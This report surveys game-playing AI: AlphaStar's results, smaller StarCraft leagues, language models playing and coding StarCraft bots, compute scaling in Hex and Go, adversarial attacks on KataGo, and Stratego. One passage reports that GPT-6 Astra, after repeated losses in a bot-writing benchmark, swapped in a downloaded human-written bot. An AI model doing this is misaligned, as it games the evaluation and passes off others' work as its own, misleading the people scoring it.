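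A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued that no set of limits would end the dispute. After speed, critics could object to the agent's perfect precision, then to its ability to take in a whole screen at once. That is probably true, but the new limits removed the two advantages that had drawn the most criticism, and the agents still did well.

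### Results on the public server

Players could opt in to the experiment, but DeepMind did not tell them when they were facing AlphaStar. The final agents reached ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three ranked in Grandmaster, the league for the top 200 players in each region, and above 99.8 percent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players in Europe. After 27 of its 44 days of training, AlphaStar was already in the top 0.5 percent.

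The final agents won 61 of 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. They won 25 of 30 as Protoss and 18 of 30 each as Terran and Zerg. Thirty games give only a rough rating, with a standard error of around 130 to 155 points under Blizzard's model if the opponents are of about equal strength. The 213-point gap between the Terran and Zerg agents could easily be due to chance, while the 440-point gap between Protoss and Zerg is more likely to be real.

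Vinyals and colleagues checked their rating method on TLO's 200 most recent games and got a rating of 6,334, almost exactly his official one. By the same model, AlphaStar's Protoss agent would win about 46 percent of its games against him. TLO was a professional but not among the best, so these ratings put AlphaStar at the level of a lower-ranked professional. The Scientific American article, reprinted from Nature, quotes the AI researcher Dave Churchill, who called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close" to a world champion.

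### What repeated play might have revealed

The blind test measured how AlphaStar did against people who weren't expecting it. Vinyals and colleagues write that the test did not directly measure how easily a player could exploit the agents over many games. Someone who plays an unknown opponent once has little chance to learn how it tends to play, and no reason to try a strategy designed to beat a machine.

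AlphaStar did not stay anonymous. After 50 games of the mid-training test, some players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind stopped that test early and later switched between accounts. Korzekwa watched replays that players had shared and saw mistakes that skilled people almost never make. AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks and stuck with strategies that weren't working.

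*AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a critique published on LessWrong soon after the paper, describes a game in which AlphaStar's factories trapped its own Terran units. Terran buildings can lift off the ground, but AlphaStar destroyed one instead and began to rebuild it before the units could get out. The critique argues that AlphaStar had only a few well-practiced plans for each race and responded poorly to strategies that had not appeared in the league. Its Zerg agents, for instance, relied on early attacks that a prepared opponent could stop, so its other agents had little practice against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game.

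DeepMind's own tests support a more favorable view. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate group of agents to follow 17 strategies, such as an early attack with cannons, and kept them out of the league so that the main agents never practiced against them. The main agents still did better against this group as training went on. But researchers had chosen the strategies in advance, and the agents that played them did not adapt to AlphaStar's weaknesses. A professional who knew the opponent and had many games to prepare would have been a harder test. MaNa said after the public test that he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

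Later games provide little more evidence. Visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, could play AlphaStar under the final limits on November 1 and 2, 2019 (Mamiit, 2019, *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II*). Neither Blizzard nor DeepMind appears to have published a full record of those games, including any against professionals. In the TL.net discussion *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), one poster wrote that Serral, the top player at the time, had beaten AlphaStar's Terran agent in a game with online commentary, but gave no link. DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete and never announced a longer match in which a leading professional could study one agent and play it repeatedly.

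## StarCraft II after AlphaStar: smaller training runs and language models

In 2020 researchers at Tencent copied AlphaStar's league on a much smaller system, and within days the main agent played little except one early attack. They changed how the league trained its exploiters and its main agent, and the new agent won 35 of 36 games against strong human players. A Beijing company, inspir.ai, beat two professionals the same year with an agent trained on even fewer game steps. Both teams made the task much smaller than DeepMind's and still relied on human games. Since then, researchers have had language models play StarCraft or write programs that play it, so far at a much lower level.

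### Why the small league failed

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) trained an agent to play only Zerg against Zerg on one map, while AlphaStar learned all three races on four maps. Training used 144 Nvidia V100 data-center GPUs and 13,440 CPU cores. The league generated new game steps at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate, but it used each step about five times, compared with twice for AlphaStar, so it processed about 20,000 steps a second, 1/30 of AlphaStar's rate.

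They also shrank the network from 139 million parameters to 20 million. Most of the reduction came from basing the value estimate on a short summary of the opponent's units and upgrades instead of everything the opponent could see.

Training began with 309,571 recorded human games. An agent that imitated them beat the built-in Elite opponent 68 percent of the time. The team then cut the training weight of waiting to a fifth of normal and of all-purpose right-click commands to a quarter, and raised the weight of rare actions to as much as ten times normal. These changes raised the win rate to 85 percent, and extra training on 1,500 games by stronger players raised it to 90 percent.

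The copied league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent kept getting better at beating its past versions. But in several attempts, it ended up using either a Zergling rush or a Roach push, two common early attacks, and the league as a whole produced few kinds of units.

Much of the trouble came from the exploiters, which had to catch up with the main agent each time they restarted from the imitation network. AlphaStar's main exploiters had up to 4 billion steps to do so, which took about 22 hours at 50,000 steps a second. Each of Tencent's exploiters had 16 GPUs, and each GPU processed 210 steps a second, so the same training would have taken

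4 × 10^9 / (16 × 210 × 86,400) ≈ 14 days.

With shorter training periods, the exploiters restarted before they were strong enough to challenge the main agent, and they fell further behind as it improved. They also started out weaker, because Tencent's imitation network sometimes lost to Platinum players, while AlphaStar's played at Diamond level, one league higher.

Limited computation may not fully explain this. Han and colleagues examined the games that AlphaStar's final Zerg agent played against people. In every game against another Zerg player, it built the same four types of fighting unit: Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens. It used a few others only against Terran and Protoss. Even AlphaStar's much larger league, then, didn't produce an agent that varied its play in Zerg against Zerg, perhaps because that match-up offers fewer good strategies to discover.

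### Three remedies

Tencent first gave the exploiters different starting points. It trained six versions of the imitation network, each on recorded games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. Six exploiters each started from one of these versions, and two more started from the general network.

The exploiters also no longer had to start over from the imitation network each time. At the end of a training period, the system looked for saved exploiters that beat the main agent in 20 to 50 percent of games and that no later exploiter had started from. It continued training from the one closest to 50 percent, or from the imitation network if none qualified. A promising attack could therefore develop over many periods, and the main agent regularly got new opponents nearly as strong as itself.

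The second remedy was a short list of rules about which units and buildings to make in response to the opponent. If the main agent saw enemy aircraft, for example, it should build a Spire or a Hydralisk Den, which unlock units that can shoot aircraft down. Human players can learn such counters from a guide, but a program may face the decision only once in thousands of steps, so it needs a huge number of games to learn it by trial and error. Tencent added a penalty to the main agent's training:

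KL(π_rule(· | s), π(· | s)) in situations s that a rule covers, and 0 in all others.

This is again the KL divergence, between the rule's recommendation and the agent's action probabilities π. If the rule names a single action and the agent gives it probability p, the penalty is −ln p, which is 4.6 at p = 0.01 and 0.7 at p = 0.5. The penalty is therefore large until the agent takes the recommended action fairly often, and ordinary reinforcement learning can still adjust the result.

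The last change was a penalty for departing from the agent's own earlier version:

KL(π_previous(· | s), π(· | s)),

where π_previous is the copy saved about 12 hours earlier. AlphaStar's agents had a similar penalty, but it always compared them with the imitation network. Tencent kept a penalty of that kind too, but suspected that staying close to a weak imitation network was holding the main agent back. Comparing the agent with a recent copy limits how fast its play can change, but not how far it can eventually move from human play. The new penalty applied only to the first four minutes of each game, and Tencent switched it on for the last 15 days of the 57-day run.

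### How far game knowledge replaced compute

To compare the remedies, Tencent ran four one-week leagues on the full set of machines, starting with the copy of AlphaStar's league and adding one remedy at a time. The new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but improved the league as a whole only slightly. The rules added a little more. The penalty for departing from the earlier version greatly improved both the main agent and the league, and ratings in the 57-day run also rose faster once the penalty was on.

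The largest gain thus appears to have come from a general training method rather than from knowledge of StarCraft. The rules made the agent take the recommended actions more often, but they covered too few situations to change its overall strength much. Game knowledge mattered more in choosing the six groups of human games, since the team tried other groups and kept the relatively competitive strategies. However, Tencent tested the last penalty only in leagues that already had the other two remedies, so nobody knows how well it works alone.

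Part of the reduction in computation also comes from the smaller task. AlphaStar's league processed about 30 times as many steps a second as Tencent's, but it prepared agents for three races, so the difference per race was about ten times. Tencent also trained for 57 days, compared with AlphaStar's 44, which reduces the difference over the whole run to about eight times. Even this may overstate the reduction, because each of AlphaStar's main agents had to learn to play against all three races.

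Tencent's main run took 144 GPUs × 57 days = 8,208 GPU-days, compared with 16,896 TPU-days for AlphaStar. The difference in compute was larger than these totals show, because each of AlphaStar's TPUs processed about 3,100 steps a second during training, roughly 15 times as many as a V100, with a larger network. Tencent's four one-week comparisons took another 4,032 GPU-days.

Four people played the agent near the end of training. Two Master-level players, from the league just below Grandmaster, lost 11–0 and 13–0, but neither specialized in Zerg. Two Grandmasters, who played their own race, lost 7–0 and 4–1. The one who won a game was a top-50 player. The agent didn't have to move a camera, but it averaged 232 actions a minute, fewer than the 259 of AlphaStar's final Zerg agent.

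The agent won eleven of its twelve games against two Grandmasters, which is good evidence that it was strong in this one match-up. The games are less informative about its weaknesses, because neither Grandmaster played the same version more than five times in a row. The Grandmaster who won a game said the agent was "not good at multitasking and counter-multitasking", meaning that it struggled when fights broke out in several places at once.

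### StarCraft Commander

In *SCC*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, StarCraft Commander (SCC), without hand-written rules. It learned to play Terran against Terran on one map. Each of its main agents processed about 800 steps a second. The table compares the three systems.

| | AlphaStar | TStarBot-X | SCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | All three | Zerg | Terran |
| Recorded human games | 971,000 | 309,571 | 105,034 |
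| Network parameters | 139 million | 20 million | 49 million |
| Steps processed per second, per main agent | 50,000 | 6,700 | 800 |
| Simultaneous matches, per main agent | 16,000 | 2,240 | 1,000 |
| Longest training of a main agent | 44 days | 57 days | 58 days |
| Had to move a camera | Yes | No | No |

Wang and colleagues say that SCC used an order of magnitude less computation than AlphaStar, but they don't give the number of GPUs, so readers can't convert this into GPU-days. They also say that each SCC agent played 30 years of StarCraft, compared with 200 years for each AlphaStar agent. The 200-year figure appears to refer to the 14-day league of January 2019. In the final league, each agent played for roughly 1,100 years, so the difference in experience is larger than they report.

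Some of the reduction in computing resources came from the network's design. Halving the width and height of its map image cut the data for each step almost in half, and the results in imitation learning were nearly the same. The policy and the value estimate shared most of their layers, which left more memory for large batches.

The team also found that imitation needs far fewer human games than DeepMind used. It trained the same network on 4,638, 15,579 and 105,034 games, and each version's win rate against the Elite opponent peaked at just over 70 percent. Games by better players helped more than additional games. With about 17,000 games by players rated above 5,300, the win rate peaked at around 85 percent. The full set became more useful with larger batches. The final network then trained on 3,458 wins by players rated above 5,500 and beat Elite 97 percent of the time.

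These results are for plain imitation, which copies good and bad moves alike. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu and colleagues improved on plain imitation using only recorded human games. Their agents, trained without self-play, won 90 percent of games against AlphaStar's earlier imitation agent.

The SCC team had the same problem in its league as Tencent. As the main agents improved, exploiters that restarted from imitation took longer and longer to become a threat. The team's solution, agent branching, was to start a new exploiter from a copy of the current main agent and reward it both for winning and for following one human strategy. Main agents following different strategies won 35 to 65 percent of their games against the ordinary main agent, so the team could pick a strategy that already worked well and develop it further.

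One such strategy was an early attack with Reapers, fast Terran units that human players often use. Exploiters rewarded only for winning struggled to learn it well. After branched exploiters had practiced it, the main agent learned to defend against it, including when human players used it. Wang and colleagues did not run a league without branching, so they can't say how much computation branching saved.

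SCC's skill carried over to situations it had not practiced in the league. Before reinforcement learning, it won 8 to 38 percent of its games against StarCraft II's strongest built-in opponent, which cheats by seeing the whole map and gathering resources faster. Afterwards it won at least 96 percent, even against the other two races and on two maps it had not used in reinforcement learning. But built-in opponents are predictable, and nobody tested SCC against human Zerg or Protoss players.

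During training, SCC played five games against each of four people, whose levels ranged from Diamond to Grandmaster, and won 17 of the 20. On June 21, 2020, it beat the professionals TIME and TooDming 2–0 each in a live event. SCC would have had a 1 in 16 chance of winning all four games if the two sides had been evenly matched, so the live result is weaker evidence than AlphaStar's 90 games on the public server.

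SCC also played under looser conditions, similar to those that players had criticized in AlphaStar's first matches. By the end of training, it averaged about 400 actions a minute, with peaks of nearly 1,000. TIME and TooDming said its control of units could still improve, and they were more impressed by how it expanded its economy and kept harassing them. Against TIME, it built a large force of Vikings, aircraft that can land and fight on the ground. Human players had seldom used this strategy, but some later adopted it.

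SCC reached this level without rules for countering units, so strong play in at least one match-up does not require them. But SCC needed human games for imitation and as a source of strategies for its exploiters. Neither SCC nor TStarBot-X shows that a small league could learn StarCraft II starting from random play.

Another way to save computation is to simplify the game. The Two-Bridge benchmark removes the economy and hidden information from StarCraft II. This makes experiments practical, but it also removes much of the game's strategy, because an agent no longer has to scout or decide what to build.

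### Language models as players

A language model can play StarCraft without training on the game itself, because the text it was trained on includes writing about the game. In a test of ten models on a text version of StarCraft II, most beat the built-in opponent at level 5, two levels below Elite.

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had more recent models play the game's 1998 predecessor, StarCraft: Brood War, against one another in 171 matches. OpenAI's Astra won all 18 of its games at its highest reasoning setting, and Anthropic's Claude Fable won 15 of 18. These win rates only compare the models with one another. No model played above beginner level, and Swerdlow thinks a human beginner with a simple early attack would have won every game.

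The models' main problem was that they were too slow. The ten best systems issued between 8 and 26 actions a minute, and older models tended to play as if the game would pause while they reasoned. In one 43-minute game, xAI's Grok 4.6 generated more than 11,000 tokens of reasoning but sent only six batches of commands and never built a fighting unit. Some models divided the work among several copies of themselves. The copy that controlled the army often sent each new unit to attack alone, with no indication that another copy was trying to assemble a larger force.

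Playing this way is also expensive. Each of Astra's games cost about $10.50 at the highest setting and $21 at the lowest, where it acted more often. Once trained, AlphaStar needed a single consumer GPU to play.

### Programs that write programs

Programmers have written Brood War bots for many years, and language models can now write them too. The bot runs on its own during the match, so the model can do its thinking beforehand. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, McPheeters (2026) gave each of nine models one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss against Protoss. The models started from a program that only gathers resources. They also got the source code of three simple demonstration bots and ready-made tools for simulating fights and analyzing maps. They could compile their code, play practice games and read reports on them, but they had no internet access. Each model did this five times,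 and each finished bot played 18 games against each of 13 opponents, ten of them competitive bots written by people.

In the results of October 15, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of any model, but its bots won only 7 percent of their games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. GPT-6.1 Sol came second at slightly more than a tenth of Astra's cost. In an earlier round, which McPheeters (2026) published as *StarSkirmish Bench* on September 26, the models' bots also played one another. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were nearly tied for first place among the models in that round.

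According to Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, GPT-6 Astra lost repeatedly to human-written bots between the two rounds, in a session that people could watch online, and then replaced its own bot with a downloaded copy of Stardust. Kotzer adds that McPheeters then restored the model's earlier code.

The hour limit put the models at a disadvantage, since Stardust dates from 2020 and its author had far longer to work on it. But the match conditions probably helped the models. The games used only three two-player maps, and McPheeters says real tournaments for human-written bots are much harder.

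A language model that writes a bot improves its play differently from a self-play agent, which improves through small changes to its network over billions of steps of play. The language model uses existing knowledge of StarCraft and programming to write explicit instructions, then reviews a few games and rewrites the parts that failed. It may need only one loss to an early attack to add a defense, while a self-play agent would have to lose to that attack many times. This takes an hour of the model's time rather than weeks on hundreds of chips, not counting the training of the language model itself.

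But the bot's opponents do not improve along with it as they do in self-play. In StarSkirmish, a model has to choose harder opponents itself, and the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots was the best predictor of its score. That doesn't prove that the practice raised the scores, and Claude Fable 5.1 did well while practicing almost entirely against weaker bots. Models were also scored against the same 13 bots they practiced against, so a model could do well by tailoring its bot to their habits, and that bot might do worse against unfamiliar opponents.

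## Go and Hex: how strength grows with compute, and what it leaves exposed

Training runs like OpenAI Five's and AlphaStar's are too expensive to repeat with ten different budgets to see how skill depends on compute, but board games are cheap enough for such experiments. In small versions of the game Hex, ten times as much training compute adds about 500 Elo points. In Go, better training methods cut the compute needed to train a top program about fiftyfold. But a program with a high rating can still have serious weaknesses. In 2022 researchers trained an opponent that won 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, even though human amateurs could beat that opponent.

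### How AlphaZero learns

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board at the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games, starting from random play.

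For each position, AlphaZero's network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Before it moves, the program looks ahead with a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of several hundred playouts. A playout starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position the search has not examined yet, which the network then evaluates. At each step, the playout takes the move c with the highest value of

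V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c)).

V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined after that move, P(c) is the network's probability for it, N(c) is the number of playouts that have tried it, and N is the total for all moves. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) sets k to 1.1 for KataGo. Suppose 100 playouts have been split between two moves. Move A has V = 0.10, P = 0.6 and 80 playouts, which gives 0.10 + 6.6/81 ≈ 0.18. Move B has V = 0.05, P = 0.4 and 20 playouts, which gives 0.05 + 4.4/21 ≈ 0.26. The next playout tries B because the search has examined it less, even though A has the higher average evaluation so far.

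The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training adjusts the network to match the search. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 percent and the search used 40 percent of its playouts on it, training raises the probability toward 40 percent. It also adjusts the win estimate toward the game's result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

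OpenAI Five had to learn from later rewards which actions had been good. AlphaZero's search gives it a training target for every move, but the search requires the full position, so the method doesn't carry over directly to games with hidden information.

### The falling cost of superhuman Go

DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes training AlphaZero with 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to update the network. In Go, after eight hours of training, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind does not appear to have published a comparable hardware total for AlphaGo Zero. The other figures below are Wu's, converted to device-days.

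| Program | Hardware | Device-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for several days | about 15,000 |
| ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication | 2,000 V100 GPUs for 13–14 days | about 27,000 |
| KataGo | about 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days | about 510 |

ELF OpenGo and KataGo used the same type of chip, so their total chip time can be compared. ELF OpenGo used about 53 times as much as KataGo. A rough count of the computation in their self-play games also gives a factor of about 50. KataGo was slightly stronger, winning 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs used 1,600 playouts a move.

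Wu then removed KataGo's improvements one at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|
| Full searches on a quarter of the moves and quick ones on the rest, so that games finish sooner | 1.37 times |
| A minimum number of playouts for unusual moves, removed from the training target if the move proves bad | 1.25 times |
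| Network layers that summarize the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65 times |
| Inputs and small rules specific to Go | 1.55 times |

Predicting ownership helps because a win or loss gives very little information about a game of hundreds of moves. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows the network which corner it was.

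The first four changes could be useful in many games and together account for a factor of 3.6. The last two rely on knowledge of Go and account for a factor of 2.6. All six together give a factor of 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short tests understate some of the gains and that differences in engineering explain part of the rest. The number of playouts may be another reason. KataGo averaged 225 to 400 playouts a move in training and ELF used 1,600, but Wu's tests compared KataGo's approach only with fixed limits of up to 600.

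*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a chess program on even less hardware, using eight GPUs for 2.5 days, or 20 GPU-days. The program reached 3,251 Elo on the paper's own scale when it searched 100,000 times per move, but only 1,658 without search. Much of its strength therefore requires computation during every game.

### Predicting strength in Hex

In Hex, two players place pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Enlarging the board makes the game harder. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 agents of different sizes on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. Training them all took about 500 GPU-hours, or 21 GPU-days.

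Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo, so weaker agents have negative ratings. For each board size and amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any agent had reached. Between random and perfect play, these ratings follow

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400,

where C is the training compute in FLOP and b is the length of one side of the board.

For an agent trained with 10^15 FLOP on a 9-by-9 board, the formula predicts an Elo rating of 7,650 − 3,870 − 4,400 = −620. For one trained with 10^16 FLOP, it predicts −110. The second agent should score about 95 percent against the first and about 35 percent against a perfect player.

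Setting the formula to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP on a 9-by-9 board. Each extra row and column multiplies this by 10^(430/510), or about 7, so an 11-by-11 board should need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. Jones's fastest agent got close to perfect play on the 9-by-9 board in just under three hours on one consumer GPU. At the same speed, the 11-by-11 board would take about six days. Jones did not test 11-by-11, because the reference program plays perfectly only up to 9-by-9. But up to that size, formulas fitted to smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added more board sizes.

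Doubling an agent's compute adds about 154 Elo points, enough to win 71 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Ten times the compute adds 400 Elo in this contest, and somewhat more in Hex. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the 400 Elo figure as a baseline for judging how efficiently AI agents use extra computation.

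Strength rose smoothly with compute. Jones had wondered whether it would jump at some point, which might have meant that an agent had discovered a key idea, but it didn't. Jones also didn't need a league or a large store of old games to keep agents from cycling through the same strategies, although this may be because the boards and networks were small.

### Training or thinking during the game

Jones also varied how much the agents searched during matches. With ten times more training compute, an agent could search about 15 times less and play equally well, until it was examining only one position per move. For example, an agent that examines 300 positions per move could manage with 20 if it had trained with ten times the compute.

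For a program that will play millions of games, more training will probably take less total compute than more search during each game, though more search may take less for a single important match.

### Other games and the limits of the formulas

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. If agents A and B have networks of the best size for their budgets, A's expected score is

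1 / (1 + (C_B / C_A)^α),

where C_A and C_B are their training compute. This is the same kind of relation as in Hex, because a constant Elo gain for each tenfold increase in compute makes the odds of winning a power of the compute ratio. In both games α was 0.55, while Jones's results correspond to about 1.3. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute should therefore win about 78 percent of games in Connect Four, compared with 95 percent in Hex. Neumann and Gros don't know why the difference is so large. They suggest the games themselves or the shape of the networks, since Jones made networks deeper as well as wider and they only made them wider.

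They also found that strength grows as the 0.88 power of network size in Connect Four when training time is not a limit. Combining the two rules gives the best network size for a budget:

best size ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.63.

With ten times the compute, the best network is about four times as large, and it is best to stop training long before the network stops improving. If the same rule held for Go, DeepMind could have made AlphaZero stronger with the same training compute by using a network up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros warn that the rule may not hold, because Go is a much larger game and AlphaZero used a different type of network. A larger network would also have needed more compute for each move.

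Zheng and colleagues found a similar relation for single-player games by comparing two agents' scores as if the agents had played a match. However, the relation does not hold in every game. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports that in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, larger networks improved up to a point and then got worse. The networks had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents trained with other settings became stronger. Games of checkers and Oware tend to end in a small set of similar positions, so these appear very often in the training data. The largest networks became more accurate in the endings but less accurate in the early positions, which matter more.

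### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

These formulas describe ratings, which come mostly from games between agents trained in similar ways. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses directly by training a much smaller network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned as AlphaZero does, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights.

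An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so the adversary started against an early version that did not search. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games, and later faced KataGo with more and more search. AlphaStar's main exploiters also progressed from easier to harder opponents.

The first adversary took only 20 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then prevented KataGo from passing too early and trained a second adversary.

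This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds it and captures it. When KataGo used 4,096 playouts a move, far more than it needs to be superhuman, the adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games. With KataGo using 10 million playouts, which take over an hour a move even on high-end home computers, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of a game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

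The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the tactic from records of the games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

Training the second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues put this at 14 percent of the compute used by then to train KataGo, which had continued training long after the 19-day run. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) later revised the share to 10 percent in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* An earlier version of the adversary, trained for 1,206 GPU-days, won 94 percent of its games.

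### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its self-play games, 0.08 percent at first, from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it then won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two defenses of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they trained a new Go program that uses a transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network mainly combines information from neighboring points, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

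| Program attacked | Playouts per move | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defenses | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds, new adversary | 512 | 5% | 81% |
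| Transformer program | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The adversary that beat the December 2023 version used a different trick. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the others in the table still used rings, with variations that a person would hardly notice.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version at 512 playouts won only 4 percent at 4,096. But that version had also become weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66 percent of games to the original KataGo. The attack on the transformer shows that the weakness is not specific to convolutional networks, but it took more than four times as much compute as training the transformer itself. Most of that compute went into the adversary's earlier training for the attack on KataGo.

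### Why strength and exploitability come apart

Suppose rings appear in one ordinary game out of 10,000 and the program loses all of those games. Fixing the problem would raise its rating by less than a tenth of an Elo point, so the flaw would not show up in any rating list. But the program is still highly exploitable, because an opponent that can create a ring in almost every game will win almost every game.

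Self-play makes such a gap hard to close. If neither copy of KataGo can attack a ring, KataGo never loses because of one and doesn't learn the defense. More training mostly improves play in positions the copies already reach. KataGo's training compute nearly doubled between the 2022 and May 2024 versions, and it practiced against rings for more than a year of that time. The later version still lost most games to an adversary trained with 9 percent as much compute.

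Tseng and colleagues found that training KataGo against any one known attack took little compute. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defense in their nine rounds. They suggest that training with a population of different agents, as in AlphaStar's league, or with methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium might find and remove such weaknesses during training, but they did not test either in Go.

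KataGo also shows how little ordinary play may reveal about a program's flaws. Enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, far longer than the four days of OpenAI Five's public Arena, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before their attack.

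## Stratego: from a multimillion-dollar effort to a few thousand dollars

In 2022 DeepMind's program DeepNash learned the board game Stratego by self-play, in a training run that would cost about $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices. The best human players could still beat it. Three years later, a university team spent less than $8,000 to train Ataraxos, which beat the most successful Stratego player in history by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Both programs learned by methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium. Tseng and colleagues suggested that such methods might remove weaknesses like KataGo's. Ataraxos played about a thirtieth as many training games as DeepNash, so cheaper chips and faster software explain only part of the difference in cost.

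### A game of hidden pieces

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players see what the two pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving the opponent without a legal move.

Some pieces are identical, such as the eight Scouts and six Bombs, so the number of ways to arrange one army is

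40! / (8! × 6! × 5! × 4! × 4! × 4! × 3! × 2!) ≈ 1.4 × 10^33.

In Texas hold'em poker, an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands. The strongest poker programs account for every hand the opponent might have, which takes more computation as the number of possibilities grows. Gabriele Farina, who helped lead the Ataraxos project, says in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026) that such techniques "definitely could not scale" to Stratego. AlphaZero's search doesn't work either, because it requires the whole position to be visible.

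Because pieces are hidden, players also need to be unpredictable. If a player only chases strong pieces with even stronger ones, the opponent can tell what the chasing piece is, but a player who bluffs too often is easy to catch.

### Why damping stops the circling

Matching pennies is a simple game with the same problem. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses one if they don't. In the Nash equilibrium, both choose heads half the time.

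Suppose the first player starts with 75 percent heads. The second player learns to choose tails, so the first moves toward tails as well, and the second then goes back to heads. Let x and y be the two players' lean toward heads, meaning the probability of heads minus the probability of tails. A simple learning rule changes them at each step by

x ← x + s(y − αx)

y ← y + s(−x − αy),

where s is the step size and α is the strength of the damping. The first term in each bracket moves a player toward the side that is currently winning. The second pulls the player back toward an even mix. The table shows how often the first player chooses heads after one full circle, if the second player starts with an even mix.

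| Step size s | Damping α | Heads at the start | Heads after one circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 75% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 75% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 75% | 73% |

Without damping, each circle is wider than the last. Strong damping shrinks the circles quickly, but weak damping shrinks them only if the step size is also small, which in this game means less than about twice the damping.

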